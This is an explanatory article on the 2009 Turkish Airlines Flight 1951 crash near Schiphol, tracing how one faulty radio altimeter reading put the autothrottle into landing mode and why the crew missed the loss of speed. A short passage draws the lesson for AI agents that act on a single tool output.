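# Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 and AI systems that act on one faulty reading

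## What happened to Turkish Airlines Flight 1951?

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 was a scheduled passenger flight from Istanbul to Amsterdam that crashed on 25 February 2009. The aircraft, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people aboard, came down in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of runway 18R at Schiphol airport. Nine people died: all three pilots, one cabin crew member and five passengers. Another 117 passengers and three cabin crew were injured, and six passengers were unhurt. The fuselage broke into three pieces, but there was no fire. Most of the deaths and serious injuries occurred in the front section.

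The authoritative account of the accident is *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the final report of the Dutch Safety Board, which independently investigates accidents in the Netherlands. Its investigators used the cockpit voice recording and about 1,100 kinds of flight measurement, and replayed the approach in Boeing's engineering simulator. They traced the crash to the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which gave a height of -8 feet while the aircraft was still about 2,000 feet up. The computer that controls the engines used that figure and cut thrust to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The computer that steers the aircraft used the correct reading from the right altimeter and kept the aircraft on its path to the runway. With so little thrust, the aircraft slowed down. The pilots did not notice in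 time, and their attempt to recover failed.

The investigators never found out why the left altimeter gave the wrong height. They concluded that it took "a convergence of circumstances" to cause the accident, including the altimeter fault, the way air traffic control lined the aircraft up for landing and the crew's late reaction.

### The instruments

The 737-800 measures its height in two ways. A pressure altimeter calculates altitude from the outside air pressure, which falls as the aircraft climbs. A radio altimeter sends a radio signal to the ground and times the reflection, which gives the height above whatever is directly below. It is most accurate close to the ground, and pilots normally see its reading only below 2,500 feet. The aircraft has a left and a right radio altimeter, each with its own computer and antennas. A reading of zero means that the main wheels are touching the runway,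 and once the nose wheel is also down, the normal reading is between -2 and -6 feet. A height of -8 feet is therefore impossible, although it is within the range the instrument can send.

Each pilot has a primary flight display, which shows the aircraft's attitude relative to the horizon, speed, pressure altitude, and height from the radio altimeter on that pilot's side. Short labels along the top show which modes the automatic systems are in.

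The autothrottle is a computer that sets engine power by moving the thrust levers. For most of an approach, it holds a speed that the crew has selected. The autopilot is a computer that steers the aircraft along a path. The 737-800 has two autopilots, and the right-hand one was flying Flight 1951. It got its height from the right radio altimeter, while the autothrottle got its height from the left one. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, describes the accident as a case of these two systems diverging. That description fits, since each system did what its designers intended for the height it received.

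Two radio signals guide an aircraft to the runway, and an autopilot can follow both. The localizer marks the line of the runway, and the glide slope marks the descent path, usually at an angle of three degrees.

If a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the air stops following its surface, so the wing loses most of its lift and the aircraft drops. Pilots call this a stall. The stick shaker warns them by vibrating the control columns a little before the stall, while the aircraft can still fly normally.

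### The three pilots

The captain, aged 54, sat on the left and was also the first officer's instructor. He had about 17,000 hours of flying experience, nearly 10,900 of them on the 737. The first officer, aged 42, sat on the right and was flying the aircraft. He had come from the Turkish Air Force eight months earlier with about 4,000 hours, but he had only 44 hours on the 737. He was qualified on the 737 and was now in the next stage of training, flying ordinary passenger routes under an instructor. This was his seventeenth such flight and his first to Schiphol.

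A captain who is teaching has less attention to spare, so Turkish Airlines put a third pilot in the cockpit for the first twenty of these flights. This safety pilot, aged 28 and with about 720 hours on the 737, sat behind and between the other two. His job was to watch and tell the captain about anything irregular. The Dutch Safety Board examined the pilots' sleep and working hours and concluded that fatigue played no important part.

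### The flight

The aircraft left Istanbul at 08:23 Turkish time. As it climbed through about 400 feet, the flight data recorder began to log wrong heights from the left radio altimeter. Nobody knows whether the pilots saw them.

Nearly three hours later, at 10:15 Dutch time, a horn sounded in the cockpit as the aircraft descended over the Netherlands, still above 8,000 feet. The horn warns pilots who are about to land without the wheels down, and it was triggered because the left altimeter was giving a height of -8 feet. It lasted about a minute and a half, with one short break, and the captain remarked "radio altimeter". It sounded briefly three more times before 10:24. Lacagnina places the change to -8 feet later, at the descent from 2,000 feet, but the recorder had already logged that value during these warnings.

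Shortly before 10:23 the first officer tried to engage the left autopilot alongside the right one, as the airline usually did for this kind of approach. The left autopilot had stored the false height and did not engage. The attempt also disconnected the right autopilot. The crew switched it back on and continued with it alone.

Air traffic control had meanwhile given the aircraft a heading that brought it onto the localizer close to the runway and slightly above the glide slope, so the crew had to descend onto it. The times, heights and speeds below come from the Dutch Safety Board's reconstruction.

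| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft meets the localizer 5.5 nautical miles from the runway |
| by 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew starts the descent; the autothrottle enters its landing mode and moves the thrust levers to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft meets the glide slope, and the autopilot begins to follow it |
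| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew extends the flaps fully, then selects a landing speed of 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed drops below the selected value |
| 10:25:37 | 500 | about 125 | The captain calls out "five hundred"; the frame around the speed reading turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | about 107 | The stick shaker starts |

The autothrottle's landing mode, which Boeing calls retard flare, normally activates below 27 feet. When the mode came on, the word "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays, and nobody mentioned it. At 10:24:36, with the thrust already at idle, the safety pilot said they had a radio altimeter failure. The captain answered with a drawn-out "okay", and the crew did not discuss the failure further.

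For the first minute or so, the idle thrust did little visible harm because the crew wanted the aircraft to lose both height and speed. After 10:25:23 it was dangerous. The speed fell by about 37 knots in 24 seconds while the crew worked through the landing checklist. A slower wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle to produce the same lift, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide slope. By the time the stick shaker started, the nose was eleven to twelve degrees above the horizon, compared with about five degrees or less on a normal approach.

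### The failed recovery

Boeing's procedure for a stick shaker warning is to push the thrust levers fully forward at once and lower the nose. Within a second of the warning, one of the pilots began to do this. The Dutch Safety Board concluded it was probably the first officer, since the control column moved forward from his side at the same moment. The levers had gone slightly more than halfway when the captain called "I have", the phrase a pilot uses to take over the controls, and the first officer most likely let go.

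The autothrottle was still on and in its landing mode. In the mode normally used at that stage of a flight, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold the selected speed, and a pilot can also adjust them by hand. In the landing mode, it pulls them back as soon as the pilot stops pushing. The levers were at idle again within about a second. One of the pilots then disconnected the autothrottle, but nobody moved the levers forward, and they stayed at idle for seven seconds. Boeing did not tell pilots in its written procedure to disconnect the autothrottle before adding thrust, or explain that the autothrottle could reduce the thrust again.

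The autopilot, meanwhile, kept raising the nose. Four to six seconds after the warning began, one pilot disconnected the autopilot, but by then the wing had stalled, at a height of 400 to 450 feet. The captain pushed the control column forward and the nose dropped to eight degrees below the horizon. The stick shaker stopped for about two seconds, then started again as the captain pulled back. The safety pilot called out the low speed three times during this time.

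The thrust levers did not go fully forward until nine seconds after the stick shaker first sounded, when the aircraft was about 350 feet above the ground. The engines needed almost four more seconds to reach full power, and the aircraft hit the ground shortly after 10:26 with its nose 22 degrees up. According to the summary in *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, the pilots were unaware of the rising nose until an automatic "pull up" call. But on the voice recording, that call comes about eleven seconds after the stick shaker began, when the crew had already been trying to recover for some time.

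Boeing's figures show why 350 feet was too little. In its simulation, a 737-800 that has just stalled loses at least 400 feet before it climbs again, even if the pilot applies full thrust immediately. It loses roughly 50 feet more for each second of delay. On Flight 1951, about five seconds passed between the stall and full thrust, so the aircraft needed around 400 + (5 × 50) = 650 feet, but it had 450 at most.

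The crew could still have saved the aircraft when the stick shaker started. In the simulator, pilots recovered with the normal technique if they began within about five seconds. They could also recover after leaving the thrust at idle for nine seconds, as long as they disconnected the autopilot immediately and kept the nose low enough to avoid the stall. They lost about 450 feet doing this, which would have brought the real aircraft almost to the ground. Unlike the crew of Flight 1951, the pilots in these tests knew what was coming. The captain had apparently last practised this recovery when he first qualified on the 737, about thirteen years earlier. The European rules that Turkish Airlines followed did not require pilots to practise it again.

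### Silent and announced failures

The left altimeter's fault was a silent failure, meaning that it sent a wrong reading in the normal format with no sign of an error. If it had marked its reading as unusable (an announced failure), a red warning would have appeared on the captain's display and the autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter.

Both kinds of failure also occur in AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned to produce text) that works toward a goal by calling tools, such as search engines, programs, databases or other models, and reading what they return, which is called tool output. A search that ends in an error message is an announced failure, and one that returns a wrong figure in the usual form is a silent failure. Does an AI agent depend on a single tool output, or a self-driving car on a single sensor, as the autothrottle depended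 on the left altimeter? Which checks would keep such a system from acting on a false reading?

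## Why did the autothrottle act as if the aircraft were landing?

One rule determined which altimeter the autothrottle on Flight 1951 used, and another determined when it started its landing mode, retard flare. Both rules worked as intended, but neither compared the altimeter's reading with another instrument's, so a single wrong height reading caused the autothrottle to cut the thrust at about 2,000 feet.

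### Choosing an altimeter

The autothrottle used the left altimeter by default. The Dutch Safety Board traces this to the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's instruments, which are on the left. The autothrottle switched to the right altimeter only if the left one signaled that it had failed.

An altimeter makes that report with a validity label, a tag that its computer sends along with each height. There are three labels:

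| Label | When the altimeter sends it | What the pilot sees | What the autothrottle should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | It has detected no fault | The height, if it is between -20 and 2,500 feet | Use the height |
| Fail warn | It has detected a fault in its own system | The letters "RA" in red | Ignore the height and use the right altimeter |
| Non computed data | It is working, but the reflected signal is too weak | No height and no warning | Ignore the height |

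An altimeter sends "non computed data" on every flight, whenever the aircraft is too high for a usable reflection. A red warning would be a false alarm in that case, so it makes sense to give it a separate label.

All three labels describe how well the altimeter is working, not whether the height is plausible. The left and right altimeters also work independently, so the left one's label could not reflect a disagreement with the right one. An altimeter that detected no fault in itself could therefore send a reading of -8 feet from an aircraft at 2,000 feet and label it normal.

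*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study of the pilots' actions written for the Board, instead says that the autothrottle always gets its height from the left altimeter. The Board's final report is the better authority on this point. It came out ten months later and describes the switch to the right altimeter several times, including in its account of the equipment tests. The disagreement does not affect the explanation of the crash, because the left altimeter did not report a failure and so the autothrottle would not have switched.

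### The rule for the landing mode

In a normal automatic landing, the autopilot raises the nose just before touchdown, a movement called the flare, so that the main wheels meet the runway gently. At the same time, the autothrottle pulls the thrust levers back to idle. It switches itself off two seconds after landing.

For the autothrottle on the accident aircraft, the rule for starting this mode comes to the following:

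```
if the left altimeter's label is "fail warn":
    use the right altimeter
else:
    use the left altimeter

if the label of the altimeter in use is "normal"
and its height is below 27 feet
and the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees
and the autothrottle is in a speed mode
and the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude
and the aircraft is not climbing or descending to a selected altitude:
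    start retard flare mode
    move the thrust levers to idle
```

Flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings to fly more slowly. Pilots set them in numbered steps, and position 15 is enough to meet the rule's flap condition. In a speed mode, the autothrottle holds the selected speed. The altitude conditions exclude an aircraft that is flying level or about to level off, since it cannot be landing.

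Almost any aircraft on its final descent meets these conditions, apart from the height. Its flaps are out, the autothrottle is holding a speed, and the autopilot is following the glide slope instead of a selected altitude. Only the height distinguishes an aircraft about to touch down from one still several miles away, and the autothrottle took that height from a single instrument. This is single-channel dependence, a design in which one source of information is enough to trigger an action even though other sources exist. The aircraft also had a second radio altimeter and pressure altimeters, all of them working.

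### Running the rule on Flight 1951

The left altimeter was wrong for most of the flight, but its wrong reading was not always the same. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Preliminary Report* (2009), the flight data recorder mostly logged 8,191 feet, the highest value it registered, even after the aircraft had descended below that height. That reading could not start the landing mode because it was far above 27 feet. When the aircraft was at about 1,950 feet, the reading changed to -8 feet and stayed there until shortly before the crash. The final report adds that the reading was also -8 feet for earlier periods, during the landing gear warnings.

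The table below applies the rule at three moments in the last minutes of the flight.

| Condition | Needed | 10:23:43, level at 2,000 feet | 10:24:09, level at 2,000 feet | By 10:24:23, descending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left altimeter's height (feet) | Below 27 | -8 | 8,191 | -8 |
| Flap position | 15 or more | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Autothrottle in a speed mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holding or moving to a selected altitude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
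| Result | | No change | No change | Landing mode starts |

The figure of 8,191 feet at 10:24:09 is based on the preliminary report. Even if the altimeter had already been reading -8 feet, the landing mode would have been blocked because the autopilot was still holding 2,000 feet.

The glide slope was now below the aircraft, so the crew had to descend to reach it. They selected vertical speed mode, in which the autopilot descends at a rate the crew chooses, and set 500 feet per minute and then 1,400. They also had to enter a lower altitude at which the descent would stop, first 1,200 feet and then 700, but the aircraft was still well above it and had not begun to level off. Selecting vertical speed therefore ended the altitude hold, the last protection the rule offered against a false height.

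Normally, the autothrottle responds to vertical speed mode by holding the selected speed, which was then 160 knots. On Flight 1951, it switched to landing mode about two seconds after the aircraft left 2,000 feet. The summary of the Dutch Safety Board's final report places this change when the aircraft began to follow the glide slope, but in the report's detailed timeline the mode had already changed by 10:24:23 and the aircraft did not reach the glide slope until 10:24:46.

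The run also explains why the reading of -8 feet had done no harm earlier. When the landing gear horn first sounded at 10:15, the crew had not yet extended the flaps. When it sounded at 10:23:43, the flaps were only at position 5 and the aircraft was flying level.

The late turn towards the runway affected when the mode started, but the mode would probably have started without it. On a normal approach, an aircraft flies level until it meets the glide slope from below, and the autopilot then stops holding the altitude and starts the descent. With the flaps at 15 and the left altimeter reading -8 feet, that change would have satisfied the rule too.

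The same aircraft had gone into the landing mode too early on each of the two previous days, with a different condition met last each time. On the approach to Damascus on 24 February, the left altimeter gave a negative height from 4,000 feet down, but the mode started only after the crew extended the flaps at about 2,500 feet. On the approach to London Heathrow on 23 February, the aircraft was already set up to land, and the mode started when the negative height appeared at 500 feet. Both crews disconnected the autothrottle, moved the thrust levers forward by hand and landed safely.

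Once the mode started, it could continue as long as the false height did. A pilot could end it by disconnecting the autothrottle or pressing the button used to abandon a landing. It could also end without pilot action if the left altimeter gave a height above 27 feet, or if it reported a failure and the right altimeter supplied a normal height above 27 feet. None of this happened on Flight 1951 before the stick shaker started.

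### One computer landing, the other still flying

The right autopilot, which had a correct height reading, was still following the glide slope. The autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, and the autopilot had no instruction to take over.

In some other phases of flight, such as a climb, the autothrottle sets a fixed thrust and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the autopilot had worked that way on this approach, it would have lowered the nose as the aircraft slowed. The aircraft would have dropped below the glide slope but kept more of its speed.

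The aerodynamics made the loss of speed worse as it went on. A wing's lift depends on the square of the speed multiplied by the lift coefficient, a number that rises as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle:

lift ∝ speed² × lift coefficient

The aircraft needed roughly constant lift to stay on the glide slope. Its speed fell from 144 knots to about 107 knots by the time the stick shaker started, so its lift coefficient had to grow by a factor of about (144 ÷ 107)² = 1.8. The autopilot raised the nose to provide this increase. Raising the nose also increases drag, which slows the aircraft further, so the nose has to rise even more.

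Raising the nose adds lift only up to a limit. According to Boeing's data, a 737-800 with fully extended flaps gets the most lift when its wing meets the air at about 20 degrees. The autopilot eventually raised the nose to about 18 degrees above the horizon. Because the aircraft was also descending, the wing met the air at about 22 degrees, and it stalled while the autopilot was still engaged.

An autothrottle in the landing mode no longer holds the selected speed and, as Dekker points out, gives no protection against flying too slowly. That makes sense a few feet above a runway, where the aircraft is meant to slow down and land, but at 500 feet the aircraft still needed that protection.

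The autopilot also made recovery harder. As it raised the nose, it trimmed the aircraft, adjusting the horizontal tail so that the aircraft would hold its new attitude without constant pressure on the controls. By the time the stick shaker started, the autopilot had trimmed the tail as far nose-up as it could. A 737's engines hang below its wings, so adding thrust also pushes the nose up. When pilots recovered manually from this condition in Boeing's simulator, they had to push the control column fully forward to keep the nose from rising too far, though they could do this with one hand.

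### Reproducing the fault on the bench

The flight data recorder stores the height from each altimeter but not its validity label, so the investigators had to test how the equipment responded to each label to work out whether the left altimeter had labelled -8 feet as normal.

They connected autothrottle and autopilot computers of the types used on the 737 to a cockpit simulator. They then met all the other conditions for the landing mode and varied the heights and labels that the computers received from the left and right altimeters. One set-up matched the accident aircraft, with a Smiths autothrottle and Honeywell autopilot computers.

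The investigators ran a test with the right autopilot engaged and a false height from the left altimeter labelled normal. The autothrottle went into the landing mode while the autopilot continued to follow the glide slope, which matched the data from Flight 1951. When they repeated the test with the same height labelled "non computed data", the landing mode did not start. They concluded that the left altimeter must have labelled at least some of its negative heights as normal when the landing mode started on Flight 1951.

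This evidence is indirect but strong. A "fail warn" label would have made the autothrottle use the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and in the tests the Smiths autothrottle ignored "non computed data", as its designers intended, so "normal" is the only label left. This conclusion applies only to this type of autothrottle, because some newer 737 software responded differently to the labels.

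The tests also showed that when one autopilot was engaged, a false height either made it raise the nose as if to land or had no effect on it, depending on which altimeter was wrong and which autopilot was in use. When both autopilots were engaged, a false height could disconnect them both.

On Flight 1951 the fault affected the engines but not the steering, which probably made it harder to notice than a fault that affected both. In an incident that Boeing reviewed in 2005, a false height reading made a 737-800 raise its nose for landing while still at 2,400 feet. The crew disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand. Pitching up that far from the runway is an obvious sign of a fault, but Flight 1951 continued smoothly down the glide slope.

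### Where the -8 feet came from

The investigators did not find a root cause for the false height. The crash had badly damaged three of the four altimeter antennas, including the left system's transmitting antenna. The investigators did not test the cables because they could not recreate the cables' condition before the crash.

The parts that survived seemed to work. The left system's receiving antenna performed almost exactly like a new one, and both altimeter computers passed the manufacturer's full test. The left computer also passed its built-in self-test after the accident, although it had been sending -8 feet during the flight. But its memory contained 58 records of an error in calculating height, compared with three in the right computer. The investigators did not examine whether these errors were related to the false readings.

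The manufacturer of the altimeter computers suggested direct coupling as an explanation, meaning that the signal passes straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving antenna without reaching the ground. The computer calculates height from the signal that arrives in the shortest time, so this direct signal would determine the reading. The altimeter reads zero at touchdown, when the antennas under the fuselage are still some distance above the ground, so a signal that takes an even shorter path should produce a negative height.

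An experiment at Boeing supports this idea. Investigators gradually reduced the electrical insulation between installed antennas until the altimeter gave a height of -8 feet and labelled it as normal. Direct coupling can therefore produce both the height and the label needed to explain the accident. It would also explain why the altimeter reported no fault, since its computer would have received a strong signal and processed it correctly.

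In another test, when someone held tools close to the antennas, the altimeter briefly gave -6 feet and -8 feet, the second of which matched the faulty reading in the accident. However, it labelled both readings "non computed data", and the accident aircraft's autothrottle would not have started the landing mode on readings with that label. The investigators could not reproduce the result.

It is less clear what could have caused direct coupling on the aircraft itself. The manufacturer suggested snow or ice, together with corrosion on the antennas and their connectors. The investigators examined 18 other antennas from Turkish Airlines 737-800s with similar complaints and found damage or corrosion on almost all of them, yet nearly all still measured the same height. The Board asked TNO, an independent Dutch research organisation, to assess the possible causes. TNO could not link a sudden jump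 in measured height to corrosion, because the altimeter's operation did not appear sensitive to it. It thought the negative values pointed to interference from another signal, but considered interference extremely improbable as the only cause.

Direct coupling remains the best-supported explanation, since no other test reproduced both the height and the label. But the investigators created the coupling deliberately, and they found no evidence that it occurred on Flight 1951.

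## Why did the pilots not notice in time?

None of the three pilots acted on the falling speed before the stick shaker started, about a minute and a half after the autothrottle entered its landing mode. One reason is that its effects looked like a normal approach, and the systems that still worked did not reveal the fault. Investigators disagree about the other reasons. Dekker mainly blamed the aircraft's design and what Boeing told pilots about it. The Dutch Safety Board accepted much of that argument, but also faulted the crew for not monitoring the speed, for continuing the approach and for the way they tried to recover.

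### Why idle thrust looked right

When the aircraft intercepted the localizer, it was about 170 feet above the glide slope. The crew had to descend steeply while slowing down, first to 160 knots and later to 144. A 737-800 has difficulty doing both at once and needs idle thrust to do it. Even at idle, the speed rose from 158 to 169 knots during the steepest part of the descent. For most of the next minute the crew had speed to lose, so they wanted idle thrust.

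The Board concluded that approaching the glide slope from above had masked the autothrottle's behaviour. On a standard approach from below, the aircraft has less height and speed to lose, so thrust levers that stayed at idle would probably have looked wrong sooner. Like more than half of the aircraft landing on this runway, Flight 1951 made a short turn. Controllers' own rules required them to offer such a turn to the crew and tell them to descend below 2,000 feet, but Flight 1951's controller did neither. Air Traffic Control the Netherlands told the Board that short turns were normal and that it saw no reason to change its practice. The Board disagreed, although it did not consider this kind of approach unsafe in itself.

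The word "RETARD" on the displays also fitted the situation, because the 737 uses it for two modes. In the first, retard descent, the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle for an ordinary descent and then changes to a mode labelled "ARM", in which pilots can move the thrust levers by hand and the system still protects against flying too slowly. The landing mode, retard flare, has neither feature. About five minutes earlier, the first officer had started an ordinary descent that put the autothrottle into a retard mode, so the word was not new. An automatic landing also displays "FLARE", but that word did not appear because the right autopilot had the correct height and was not landing.

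A pilot could still have recognised the wrong mode. After the crew selected vertical speed mode, the label should have been "MCP SPD", which means that the autothrottle is holding the selected speed. Boeing's pilot manual included this rule. Dekker thinks that the first officer, who was on his seventeenth flight in a 737, was unlikely to have it in mind. That is reasonable, but the captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737 and was probably the one who selected vertical speed mode.

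The false height of -8 feet appeared only on the captain's display, in the normal colour and with no warning beside it. The first officer, who was flying, had a correct height on his display, and his autopilot was following the glide slope accurately. The 737 has an alert for a disagreement between its pressure altimeters, but it had none for the radio altimeters.

737 pilots mostly deal with faults by looking up a warning light in a handbook. This fault had no warning light and no handbook entry. Boeing told the Board that it did not write a checklist after the accident because a checklist has to start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, and this one came with no alert.

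### What the manuals left out

The crew knew that something was wrong with a radio altimeter, but they had no way of knowing that it affected the engines. In the pilots' manual, Boeing explained that each of the two flight control computers, which run the autopilots, gets its height from its own altimeter. The computer-based course for 737 pilots taught that the autothrottle moves the thrust levers on commands from the flight control computer. A pilot using the right-hand autopilot would naturally conclude that the autothrottle was using the right-hand altimeter too. Boeing did not mention in either place that the autothrottle used the left-hand one.

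To see whether Turkish Airlines' training was unusual, Dekker examined another approved training programme for the 737. Pilots studied for ten days, mostly on their own, and then took an exam of sixty multiple-choice questions, having been given the answers in advance. One question was about what happens when the first officer's radio altimeter does not work. The correct answer was that pilots should not use the right autopilot for the approach. A wrong answer was that the autothrottle would no longer bring the thrust to idle for landing. Pilots who learned this would associate each altimeter with the autopilot on its own side. Turkish Airlines trained its new pilots for considerably longer, but used the same Boeing manuals.

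Dekker and the Board agree that the crew could not have known about the link between the left altimeter and the autothrottle. Dekker also suggests that the crew may have set up the cockpit to protect the approach from the faulty altimeter. This is less likely, because the right autopilot had been on since the departure from Istanbul, as was usual at Turkish Airlines when the first officer was flying, and shortly before 10:23 the crew tried to switch on the left one as well. The crew could still have believed that the approach was protected without having planned it. When the safety pilot reported a radio altimeter failure, nothing the captain had learned connected that failure with thrust.

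### Seventy seconds of expected behaviour

Dekker divides the loss of speed into two parts. The first began at 10:24:13, when the crew selected vertical speed mode, and lasted 70 seconds. During this time the aircraft descended, met the glide slope and slowed down, all as the crew expected. At 10:25:23 it reached 144 knots, and the autothrottle should have moved the thrust levers forward to hold that speed, but they stayed at idle. Dekker says the second part lasted about 30 seconds, though by the Board's times the stick shaker started after only 24 seconds.

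In the second part, the sign of trouble was something that did not happen, which Dekker calls a non-event. The speed kept falling, the thrust levers stayed where they were and the label was still "RETARD". To notice the problem, a pilot had to know that the speed should level off at 144 knots and check it around the time it should have done so. The first officer may have had his hand on the levers, as is standard practice, but levers that stay still are easy to ignore.

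Dekker cites several studies in which people monitoring changing processes had difficulty detecting non-events. His explanation is that human senses respond mainly to change, and that people turn their attention to other tasks when they perceive none. The lack of change also distinguishes Flight 1951 from most cases of automation surprise, researchers' term for an automatic system doing something its operators did not expect. Pilots usually discover such a surprise because the aircraft starts to behave strangely, but on Flight 1951 it kept behaving as it had before.

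Pilots also miss many of the labels that show a change of mode. Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001), whose results Dekker reports, found that pilots did not look at the label for 62 percent of the automatic changes they had not expected, and for 53 percent of the changes they had made themselves. Björklund and colleagues (2006) tracked the eyes of both pilots on twelve flights and recorded 512 mode changes. The crews followed the airline's full procedure for checking and announcing a change only 29 times, and they never looked at about two in five of the labels. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to check mode changes but not to call them out, so it is unsurprising that nobody mentioned "RETARD".

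Reliable automation makes people worse at monitoring. According to a 2004 report by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, people were poor at detecting failures in consistently reliable automation, even after a catastrophic failure, and training made no significant difference. They did better when the automation's reliability varied. Dekker uses this finding to argue that telling pilots to watch more closely will not prevent a similar accident.

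The crew missed the falling speed as well as the label. Speed is one of the basic things pilots monitor, and Dekker's explanation of why they missed it is weaker than his explanation of why they missed the label. He argues that changes are harder to see on the moving speed scale of a modern display than on a round dial with a pointer. He also describes a DC-10 that crossed the runway threshold in New York in 1984 about 50 knots too fast, after its autothrottle had failed to slow it down. That aircraft had round dials, and its autothrottle had been unreliable for a month. The case is therefore evidence against both his argument about displays and the idea that crews watch unreliable automation closely. Dekker accepts that the speed display alone cannot explain the accident.

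### The signs in the cockpit

The crew had many signs that something was wrong, although most did not concern the thrust or the speed.

| Time | Sign | Where it appeared | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15 to 10:23 | The landing gear horn sounds several times | Audible to everyone | A false height |
| 10:22:59 | The left autopilot does not engage and the right one disconnects | Control panel, with an audible warning | A false height, but also a step the crew had missed |
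| During some of the horn warnings, and again in the final descent | Height of -8 feet | Captain's display | A false height |
| 10:24:14 | "RETARD" | Both pilots' displays | The wrong autothrottle mode |
| Shortly after 10:24:09 and 10:24:46 | Two steering guidance bars disappear, one after the other | Captain's display | A false height |
| Between 10:25:10 and 10:25:17 | Amber speed brake light | Instrument panel | A disagreement between the altimeters |
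| From 10:25:23 | Speed below 144 knots, thrust levers still at idle | Both displays and the levers | Too little thrust |
| About 10:25:37 | Flashing amber frame around the speed | Both displays | A dangerously low speed |
| By 10:25:47 | Nose eleven to twelve degrees above the horizon | Both displays | A dangerously low speed |

Several of these signs were misleading. The steering bars disappear by design below 50 feet, but pilots had no information linking their disappearance to the radio altimeter. Once the wheels were down, the crew had good reason to think that the problem behind the landing gear horn was over. Dekker uses the term "diagnostic displacement" for a fault in one system that shows up as a warning from another.

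For example, the aircraft detected that its left and right radio altimeters disagreed, but the crew could see this only as a problem with the speed brakes, which are panels that rise from the wings after landing. Pilots set them in advance to rise automatically. A green light confirms the setting, and an amber light warns of a fault. On Flight 1951 both came on, the amber one because the altimeters disagreed. The crew moved the lever in and out of position three times, then continued with "speed brake armed, green light". Boeing's handbook contained a procedure for the amber light, but nobody mentioned it.

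The pilots did not need to diagnose the fault to respond to the last three signs in the table, because a pilot who sees that the speed is too low on an approach needs to add thrust, whatever the cause. Dekker distinguishes between information available in a cockpit and information a busy crew can observe. The distinction is useful, but how much it excuses the pilots depends on what they were doing at the time.

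### What the crew was doing

When "RETARD" appeared, one of the pilots was setting a descent rate and a lower altitude on the control panel and checking the aircraft's path against the glide slope. The first officer would normally do this, but the Board concluded from the speed and order of the selections that the captain probably did it. The reading he needed for the descent rate was on the opposite side of the display from the autothrottle label.

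Ten seconds later, the approach controller told the crew to call the tower. The safety pilot then reported the altimeter failure before the captain made the call. The captain acknowledged the report and called the tower. He received permission to land at 10:24:48 and read it back four seconds later, so the safety pilot had little opportunity to mention the failure again.

At 10:25:04 the captain called out 1,000 feet. He waited about five seconds, then asked for the final flap setting himself, although this was the first officer's job. About four seconds later, he reminded the first officer that they had not completed the landing checklist. Dekker suggests that the captain was giving his student time to remember each step, which would fit his reputation as a patient instructor. If so, the teaching took about nine of the 43 seconds between 1,000 feet and the stick shaker.

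The checklist took up almost all of the 24 seconds when the speed was too low. The two pilots went through the speed brakes, landing gear and flaps, whose levers and lights are in different parts of the cockpit. As they did so, the captain told the first officer to take the items one at a time. The runway lights were probably also just coming into view, since the aircraft was about 2.5 nautical miles from the runway and visibility was 4,500 metres.

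The captain's checklist may have blocked his view of the speed display. Turkish Airlines printed the checklist on a large card, and Dekker found that a pilot in the left seat would most plausibly hold it in front of the control column, where it covers the display. But nobody knows how the captain held it, and the first officer had a clear view of his own display.

The safety pilot was there to catch what the others missed, but he was also busy. He confirmed that the cabin was ready, and then the captain asked him to tell the cabin crew to take their seats. By the time he finished the announcement, the speed was about 110 knots and the stick shaker was about to start. The Board concluded that having a safety pilot on board had not worked well enough.

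Dekker rejects the view that the whole approach was rushed. The crew had lowered the wheels and set the flaps to 15 before reaching the localizer, which shows they had anticipated the short turn. Someone, most likely the captain, had been whistling about three minutes earlier. Dekker's argument is persuasive for the time before the descent. But once the descent began, the radio calls, the final flap setting and the checklist all fell within about 80 seconds, and the Board describes the crew as working under pressure until the stick shaker started.

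### Pilot error or design?

The Board's case against the crew is strongest on the decision to continue the approach. In poor visibility, Turkish Airlines required pilots to abandon the approach and climb away if they had not completed all preparations for landing by 1,000 feet. Most airlines have a similar rule, partly so that pilots are free to monitor the aircraft during the last part of the descent. The crew passed 1,000 feet without selecting the final flap setting or starting the checklist.

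Dekker replies that crews around the world often continue in such cases and almost always land safely. He cites NASA research on what psychologists call plan continuation. When early signs suggest that an approach is going well, crews rarely give it up because of later, weaker signs. In the cases studied, three out of four decisions that later proved wrong fitted this pattern. He also describes an unread checklist as perhaps the weakest reason for a crew to turn back. But the crew had more left to do than read a checklist, because the flaps were also not in their landing position at 1,000 feet.

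His argument explains why the crew continued, but it does not weaken the case for the rule. At 1,000 feet the speed was still 160 knots, and it did not fall below the selected value for another 19 seconds. If the crew had pressed the button to abandon the landing, the autothrottle would have left its landing mode, even if they knew nothing about the altimeter.

The evidence on speed monitoring is more divided. The Board names the failure to monitor speed and nose position as a cause of the stall, and both were visible to the pilots. Crews on the two previous days had noticed the same fault and intervened. But thrust dropped suddenly late in the approach to Heathrow, which gave that crew a cue that the crew of Flight 1951 did not have. The Board itself found that the cockpit indications and warnings were not enough to ensure that a crew would recognise the loss of speed early, and it recommended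 that Boeing and the regulators consider an audible warning. This supports Dekker's view that the design relied too heavily on where the pilots happened to be looking.

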